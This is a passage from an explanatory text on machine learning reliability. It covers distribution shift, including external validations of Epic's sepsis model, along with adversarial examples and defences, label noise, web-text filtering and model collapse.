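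Varied data can also have drawbacks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples that contradict misleading correlations. Including more kinds of correlation improved accuracy on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data but lowered it on ordinary examples.

Recent vision-language models still fail under some shifts. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews evidence that image distortions can greatly reduce their performance. In *OODBench* (2026), one open model got 85% of answers right on familiar kinds of images, 48% on a set of unusual ones and 40% on a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. A score well below chance means the examples systematically mislead the model, so a drop this large is probably not typical of moving to a new setting. Scores on tests built from difficult cases can also rise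 very quickly as models improve. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than that one, each percentage point gained on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Epic, which sells medical-records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients who were not in its development data. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

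According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model's AUC was 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), lower than earlier reports had suggested. Its alerts identified 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of alerts were correct. It flagged about 840 stays with sepsis, missed about 1,700, and raised more than 6,000 false alarms.

A lower rate of sepsis at Michigan could have reduced the share of correct alerts, as in the 5% example. It could not by itself have reduced the AUC, which compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, regardless of how many are in each group. Either the patients or their records differed in other ways, or the studies measured different things. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that the definition of a case strongly affects measured performance, and that patients, medical practice and data quality all vary between hospitals.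 The Michigan figures show that the model performed poorly there by the study's definition of sepsis, but they do not isolate the effect of distribution shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of this model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, as an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training may partly explain these results, but Epic also changed the type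 of model and the definition of sepsis. Most alerts were still false, and performance varied considerably between institutions, so the study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

### Training on several domains

Domain generalisation methods are meant to prepare a model for a new setting without using any data from it. The training data come from several settings, or domains, such as four hospitals, and the method is designed to find patterns that hold in all of them. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), for example, proposes making the distribution of losses similar across the training domains. The usual test leaves one domain out of training and measures the model's accuracy on it.

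*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on DomainBed, a testbed the researchers built from seven datasets. When they implemented it carefully, plain training, which pools the examples and minimises their average loss, matched the best methods across all the datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. If researchers choose the model by its accuracy on the left-out domain, that domain no longer counts as unseen.

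Later work reports gains over this baseline, but the benchmarks have problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet already carry information about test domains that resemble ImageNet. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that plain training often performs best because many benchmarks lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. That is plausible, since minimising the worst group's loss did help with the waterbirds and landbirds, where the researchers knew the shortcut and some training pictures contradicted it. DomainBed's result is a good reason to distrust general claims of robustness to new domains, but it does not show that these methods are useless against a known shift.

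### Recalibration, monitoring and abstention

Once a model is in use, its operators can adjust its probabilities to local conditions. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to be ill. With some labelled local cases, we can fit two numbers, a and b, in

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's original probability and p′ the corrected one. In the label-shift example, b is 1 and a is −ln 19, or about −2.94, which turns a probability of 90% into 32%. Recalibration with a positive b leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUC. It would have made the Michigan hospital's risk estimates more honest, but would not have made the model any better at telling septic patients from the rest.

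Operators also need to know when conditions have changed. They can monitor the distribution of inputs or the share of positive predictions, and Lipton and colleagues provide a statistical test for label shift. For chatbots, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) proposes a way to measure natural changes in what users ask, without labelled answers. But a change in inputs may be harmless, and monitoring inputs may miss a concept shift.

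Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its behaviour, again without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that most of these methods work well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts and on subgroups with strong spurious correlations. The subgroup failures may occur because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. Labelling a random sample of recent cases is safer. With 400 cases, an accuracy estimate near 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large drop, though not one confined to a small subgroup.

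Abstention lets a model pass a case to a person when its confidence is low or the input looks unfamiliar. Shortcuts weaken this protection too. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, they wrongly accepted 37% of unfamiliar images without the training data's shortcut and 74% of those with it. For example, if a hair-colour classifier had learned to associate hair colour with gender, a bald man could pass as a familiar case. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports better detection of wrong predictions on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, but the larger shift to ImageNet-A showed the limits of methods that judge new images by their similarity to old ones.

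## Robustness to inputs chosen to cause errors

A dirty lens changes a model's inputs without regard to what the model gets wrong. An attacker can instead search for the change that does the most harm. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, in order to cause an error. (Data poisoning, by contrast, alters the training data.)

Let B(x) be the set of alterations an attacker may make to an input x. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error of a model f as

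P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x)]

so a single successful alteration is enough to count a case as an error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. B(x) usually contains everything within a distance ε of x. Under the most common measure of distance, ℓ∞, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

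Performance under a natural shift depends on the average error over the inputs that occur. Suppose each test image has a million alterations within ε, and a network gets 100 of them wrong for every image. Its error on randomly altered images is 0.01%, but its robust error is 100% because every image has at least one alteration that the network gets wrong.

### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear model, whose score is Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who wants a higher score adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. This raises the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With 1,000 inputs, weights that average 1 in size and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 10, although no input changes by more than 0.01.

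Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out. If each of 1,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, and every weight has size 1, the score typically changes by 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3. The effect of a deliberately chosen change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so a model can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a deliberate change too small to see.

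For a neural network, the fast gradient sign method uses the slope of the loss with respect to each input instead of the weight. It moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training the network on images altered this way reduced the error to 17.9%, but training it on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

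*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear around an image and found that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. It concluded that the linear explanation is false. The explanation is certainly not a literal description of deep networks, but its arithmetic still shows that a model with many inputs can be vulnerable without any unusual flaw.

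### Adversarial training

The standard defence, adversarial training, is a form of data augmentation that uses the most harmful alterations it can find. It chooses the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where Δ contains the permitted changes δ. Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, a typical procedure for CIFAR-10 is:

1. Start from a random change within ε.
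2. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any total change that exceeds ε.
3. Repeat the second step ten times. This approximates the inner maximum.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. This is one step towards the outer minimum.

For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which lowers the score of the correct answer by ε Σ|wᵢ|. This reduction resembles an L1 penalty, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it is subtracted from the model's score instead of added to its loss, so it stops mattering once the model is right by a wide margin.

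### Attacks and certificates

For deep networks, step 3 finds a harmful alteration but not necessarily the worst one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may give a lower figure. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) names gradient masking as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. Gradient masking makes the slopes of the loss useless for finding adversarial examples but does not remove the examples. Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and compare results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

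Certified defences instead provide a lower bound by proving that no change within ε alters the model's answer on a given input. In the linear example, no permitted change can move the score by more than 10, so an input with a score of 12 is safe from all attacks within ε, including ones not yet invented.

Exact proofs of robustness take too much computation for large networks, so most methods calculate bounds that may be looser than necessary. One method tracks the range of values that each unit can take. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and adding the two ranges gives −2 to 2, although x + (−x) is always 0. Such a method can fail to certify an input even when no attack could change the network's prediction.

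Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If 90% of copies get the same answer under normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.32 can alter the result. The 90% has to be estimated from a sample, so this guarantee holds only with high probability. It also covers only small changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far above the 0.32 limit.

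A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. A model that labels every picture a cat never changes its answer, so even its wrong answers can be certified. The useful figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that for some problems, one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy. Each input consists of d numbers, which equal a fixed pattern θ for one category and −θ for the other, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. A learner who sees a single example can use that example's numbers as the weights of a linear model, reversing their signs if the example belongs to the second category. On new inputs, the score for the correct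 answer averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the model misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000.

If an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.25, robust error is about 50%. The weights average about 4.1 in size, mostly because of noise in the one training example, so the attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or roughly 10,200. Averaging three training examples reduces the noise in the weights and brings robust error below 1%.

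The gap widens as the dimension d grows. If σ grows in proportion to d^¼, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With 10,000 times as many dimensions, robust accuracy would require about 100 times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better.

The result depends on the distribution of the inputs. If every input is exactly 1 or −1, rounding removes a shift of 0.25, and the robust task needs hardly any more examples than the ordinary one. MNIST's pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 47%, about 50 points below the same network's robust accuracy on its training images.

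### Robust overfitting

Large networks can often train until they fit every example without losing accuracy on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first reduction in step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. It is also overfitting in the comparative sense, since an earlier version of the same network would have predicted better.

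Early stopping recovers nearly all of the lost robustness. When Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network and used robust error on 1,000 validation images to decide when to stop, robust test error was 46.9%. The lowest at any point in training was 46.7%. Without early stopping, weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation did worse. Wider networks still did better than narrow ones, so the damage came from longer training, not network size.

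Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the lowest robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. This supports the view that robust training has too few examples.

A different failure, confusingly called catastrophic overfitting, affects networks trained against single-step attacks, which take little compute. In one experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), with ε = 16/255, such a network classified 74.6% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack, so validation on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

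### Real but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that do predict the answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. With two categories, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. If a feature's average is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 0.8, the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training can still rely on such a feature because it helps predict the answer.

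"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each image was altered slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, and was then labelled with that category. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", though people would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images did well on the unaltered test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

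In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the trained network had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness. The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both are likely to have learned the same fragile features.

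Critics have raised several objections:

- Some adversarial examples do not use such features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network could not learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, but reply that fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable.
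- Gabriel Goh noted that the formal definition would also count a mixture of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed on the original test images.
- *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the features belong to the objective world or are artefacts.

The last objection seems the hardest to answer. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment cannot show that fragile features are better than a shortcut, such as a trace of how people processed the photographs.

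### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists a 2019 model with a robust accuracy of 59.5% at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record from 71.1% to 73.7%. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. A network modified this way reached 75.3%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still ranked that network first in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

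| Accuracy in % | Most robust model, under attack | Most robust model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have different designs. The 41 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same design had clean accuracy 7.9 points lower on average.

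Much of the recent progress has relied on synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, slightly more than the previous record. Networks and computing budgets also grew, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from synthetic data. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10, so they can add little new information about the world. Their success suggests that earlier methods were still some way below the robustness achievable with the 50,000 real images.

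Scaling up current methods will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the trends in their experiments that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this figure would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10²¹ for their own record.

### Do small-distance attacks matter?

Part of the remaining gap may come from a fault in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Average human accuracy was about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.5%, compared with about 96% for people. Three raters from the research team are a weak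 basis for exact figures, but their judgments suggest that invalid images explain a minority of the network's errors.

A more serious criticism is that real attackers need not keep their changes small. A spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still sells the product. Robustness to one kind of change may also give little protection against another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks that had been hardened against small changes to every pixel. When the attacker could change only 20 pixels, but by any amount, the strongest attacks reduced most of the networks to very low accuracy.

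Defenders of small-distance tests can reply that the tests are useful even if nobody attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has not learned the intended concept if its answer depends on differences too small for a camera to record. Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world, where the viewing angle changes. Rice and colleagues recall that researchers once thought such examples would fail there, until Anish Athalye and colleagues showed otherwise in 2017.

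Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, while the most robust model gets 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked images right. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If an error caused by an attacker is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to less than 0.1%.

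## What training data quality means and how poor data harm a model

Measurements from an instrument that always reads too high will harm any model trained on them, however well the training method avoids overfitting. Data can have many other faults, and a fault that makes a dataset unusable for one purpose may not matter for another. X-rays of adults, for example, could be excellent for training a model to diagnose adults but useless for training one to diagnose children. Richard Wang and Diane Strong therefore defined data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers", a definition that *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) quotes along with several competing ones.

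### The parts of quality

Researchers usually divide data quality into dimensions they can measure separately. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) gives accuracy, completeness and timeliness as examples and mentions an international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 25012. Researchers' lists of dimensions differ in length and wording, but eight dimensions cover most of the faults that matter in training data.

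| Dimension | Example of a fault in a collection of chest X-rays | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Software misreads "no pneumonia" in a report as "pneumonia" | Share of labels that experts confirm |
| Correct inputs | Some images have inverted colours | Share of images that pass technical checks |
| Completeness | A third of the patients have no recorded age | Share of fields filled in |
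| Coverage | The collection contains no children | Number of examples of each kind of case the model will meet |
| Balance | There are 50 healthy patients for every ill one | Ratio of the largest category to the smallest |
| Uniqueness | The same image appears several times | Share of records that are distinct |
| Currency | The images come from scanners that hospitals no longer use | Age of the records |
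| Known origin | Nobody knows which hospitals supplied the images | Share of records with a documented source |

Improving a dataset in one respect can make it worse in another. Including equal numbers of ill and healthy patients gives a model more cases of illness to learn from, but it also trains the model as if half of all patients were ill. Discarding old records makes a dataset more current but smaller.

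Filters that remove bad text can also reduce coverage. The web dataset C4 leaves out any page that contains a word from a blocklist. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in the English typical of white Americans. If African American English made up 1% of documents before such a filter, it would make up only about 0.6% afterwards.

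### When wrong labels cancel out

Suppose every yes-or-no label in a dataset has a 20% chance of being flipped, whatever the case. If the true probability of "yes" for some input is η, the probability of "yes" in the data is

0.8η + 0.2(1 − η) = 0.2 + 0.6η

This is above one half exactly when η is, so the best prediction for every input stays the same. But the probabilities change, and a model that learns them perfectly will give a probability of only 80% to an answer that is certain.

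If a share ρ of the labels in a data set with K categories is changed at random to one of the other K − 1, each example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ρ and gets each wrong one with probability ρ/(K − 1). The correct label therefore remains the most common as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K. With ten categories, this holds even when almost 90% of the labels are wrong. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that below this threshold certain networks approach the lowest achievable error as the training set grows.

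That result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the errors cancel only if there are enough similar examples. Suppose a method labels each kind of case by majority vote among the training examples of that kind. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the vote is wrong about 0.04% of the time with 25 examples of a kind, but 10% of the time with three. When 40% are flipped, the vote is wrong about 15% of the time even with 25 examples. Random errors therefore do the most harm to rare cases.

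### When they do not

Now suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients have an unusual form of pneumonia, which its doctors always record as bronchitis. Only 2% of the labels are wrong, compared with 20% in the example of random flips, but every patient with this condition is mislabeled in the same way. A model trained on these records will learn to label such patients as having bronchitis. As with the instrument that reads too high, neither more data nor a test set from the same source will reveal the mistake.

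Errors in one direction can do even more damage. If doctors record 60% of ill patients as healthy, a patient with probability η of being ill is labelled "ill" with probability 0.4η, which never exceeds 40%. The most accurate model of those labels therefore classifies every patient as healthy.

The share of wrong labels alone is a poor guide to how much label noise harms a model. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On handwritten digits, their best network still classified 91% of test images correctly with 100 random labels for every correct one. At that ratio, only about 11% of the training labels were right, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, with five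 random labels for every correct one, the right category was among a network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang's experiment on partly randomised labels, in which test error rose steadily, but in that experiment each random label replaced a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. Their networks also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

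The researchers also tested less even noise, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and some wrong categories more likely than others. The network performed well until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. But in all these experiments the wrong label depended at most on an image's category, never on anything else about the image. The results are therefore no evidence in favour of the hospital's model, because its labels are wrong for one recognisable group of patients.

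### Damaging tables on purpose

Labels are only one dimension of data quality. In *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (2025), Mohammed, Budach and colleagues compared several dimensions by damaging tables of data in controlled steps and measuring how 19 algorithms performed. An earlier version of the paper (2022) gives detailed results for 15 algorithms and nine datasets, each with 1,000 to about 15,000 rows.

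| Type of damage | Effect on predicting categories | Effect on predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | High | High |
| Wrong inputs | High | High |
| Wrong labels or target values | High | High |
| Unequal category sizes | Moderate | Moderate |
| Duplicate rows | Low | Moderate |
| Several names for the same value | Low | Low |

The "high" ratings reflect severe damage to the data. When at least 80% of the training labels were right, most classifiers lost no more than about 10% of their F1 score (a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases). They did worse than a crude baseline only when the share of correct labels was 1/K or less, which is the threshold in the formula for random flips. Classifiers also lost little when less than 40% of the training values were missing. They did much worse when values were missing only from the test data, because they had not been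 trained on data with gaps.

Duplicates had almost no effect on the larger tables. But on a table of 1,000 loans, adding just 5% duplicates lowered a neural network's performance, probably because individual rows then had too much influence.

The experiments don't establish 80% correct labels or 40% missing values as safe limits, because the researchers chose at random which labels and values to damage. According to *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026), corruption in real tables is often uneven, and the records may show only which columns are unreliable, not which rows. If income is missing mostly for poor applicants, a lender's model could perform badly for them even with 95% of the table complete.

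Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of network, pretrained for tables in general, that predict the answers for new rows from labelled rows supplied with them. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) found, in more than 10,000 experiments, that errors in some rows also changed how such a model represented the correct ones.

### Filtering web text

Nobody labels the text on which language models are pretrained, so its quality depends mainly on which documents developers keep. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 snapshots of the archive into a training set:

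1. Extract the main text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text, but it contains too many menus and other page furniture.
2. Remove pages from a list of adult sites, pages that a language classifier does not score as English with at least 0.65, and pages that are repetitive or fail simple quality rules. About 36 trillion tokens remain.
3. Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot, which leaves 20 trillion.
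4. Apply further rules that improved models in experiments, such as dropping lines that mention cookie policies. The result is FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens.
5. For a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keep only pages that a classifier rates as highly educational. This leaves 1.3 trillion, less than 4% of the text that survived step 2.

The team tested its choices by training pairs of models with 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their data. Surprisingly, removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together hardly helped. In a snapshot from 2013, only a tenth of the text survived, and a model trained on it performed worse than one trained on the removed text. The surviving text also contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages survived only if they had no near-copy in any later snapshot, and good pages probably stay online longer, which would make them more likely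 to be removed.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a benchmark for comparing datasets. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Better text extraction alone added at least 2.5 points to a score on which random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model 100. The choice of filtering model mattered even more. MMLU accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. The best filter was a simple classifier, trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad text, that looks at single words and pairs of words. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training data.

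With their final dataset, a model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens reached 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. The two models used different training recipes, so the experiments with a fixed recipe are better evidence that the data made the difference. The ranking of datasets also changed little with model size, so researchers can test filters on small models.

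But in these experiments, good text means text that raises benchmark scores. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects text that resembles school materials, and the dataset improved results most on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, which resemble school exams. The same filter might be a poor choice for a model meant to understand casual conversation.

### How strict a filter should be

A strict filter also leaves less text. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's filtering rules and found that keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%.

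How strict a filter should be depends on how long the model will train. If a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool of 10 trillion tokens, ten passes over that tenth are worth about 7.8 trillion new tokens of the same quality, by the formula for repeated text with R\* at 15. The filter is then worthwhile if the text it keeps is appreciably better than average. In a run ten times as long, 100 passes over the best tenth are worth only 16 trillion tokens, while ten passes over the whole pool are worth 78 trillion. Dan Su and colleagues at Nvidia made a similar argument in *Nemotron-CC*, presented in 2025. They objected that filters like those of FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM discard about 90% of the text, and built a dataset that matched DataComp-LM's on MMLU and had four times as many unique real tokens.

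Large amounts of poor text can harm a language model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Shuo Xing and colleagues continued training four language models on posts from the social network X. Models trained on short, popular posts or on sensational ones became worse at reasoning and at using long texts than models trained on the same amount of other posts. Further training on clean data repaired only part of the damage. The models were fairly small and the share of poor text was extreme, so the experiment does not show how much harm the same posts would do as a small part of a pretraining set.

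Some toxic text may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic output easier to suppress. After suppression, models that had seen toxic text had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. Whether this holds for much larger models is an open question, but it is a good reason to consider later training when judging a document's value.

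### Training on the output of other models

The web increasingly contains text written by models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of generative models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost information about the real data, an effect called model collapse.

When each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, rare items disappear first. A word that accounts for one in 1,000 words of real text has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. A simple model that copies the word frequencies in that sample will never produce the missing word, so no later model in the chain can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the end of this process, when the model produces only a single token.

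Errors also accumulate when each model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n real measurements with variance σ², so its expected squared error is σ²/n. Each later model draws n values from a normal distribution centred on the previous estimate, with the same variance, and averages only those values. Each generation adds σ²/n to the expected squared error, which reaches 100σ²/n at the hundredth model.

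The outcome is different if every generation keeps all the earlier data, including the real measurements. The new values in generation i then make up only 1/i of the total, so they add σ²/(i²n) to the error. The sum can never exceed

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = (π²/6)(σ²/n) ≈ 1.64σ²/n

In contrast to the more alarming accounts, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing them. Adding fresh real data also works. In the example, the error levels off at about 5.3σ²/n if a tenth of each generation's values are new real measurements. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and examines how large the samples must be to limit the drift. In the example, the error stays below 1.65σ²/n even with complete replacement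 if generation i draws i²n values.

Synthetic data can harm a model even without causing collapse. An error of 1.64σ²/n is worse than the σ²/n from the real measurements alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulated synthetic data has the same disadvantage. Researchers also use "collapse" to mean several things, including unlimited growth in error, the loss of all but a few kinds of output, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. A proof that rules out one may not rule out the others.

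The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, and reports that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Developers who still have their older data are unlikely to train exclusively on synthetic data. The simple examples of collapse also leave out any selection of the output. In Kim's and Bartoldson's experiments, generated text and images improved models. The researchers produced this data for a purpose and, in the best runs, mixed it with real examples. Checking synthetic examples against the world, for instance by running generated code, adds information that the model did not have.

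### Data cascades

Experiments on data quality usually begin with a known fault, but in practice a fault may be discovered only after a model is in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) define a data cascade as a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and grows over time. In one of their examples, developers used noise-free images to train models to detect eye disease. Once the models were in use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make them fail. The training images were too clean for the purpose, so they were poor data by the definition of quality as fitness for use.

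Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were applying AI in fields such as health and conservation. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. Forty-nine (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more in a given project. The consequences included expensive rework, abandoned projects and harm to communities. The researchers blame incentives that reward work on models more than work on data, and consider most cascades avoidable.

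The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not the share of AI projects that fail because of data. The researchers found participants through professional networks, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants, so the sample was not random. The interviews, held in 2020, relied on people's own accounts of what went wrong, mostly in places where good data are scarce. The study is strong evidence that such chains happen in serious projects and are hard to notice early. It does not cover how often faults in models, software or planning cause comparable harm.

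### Requirements in European law

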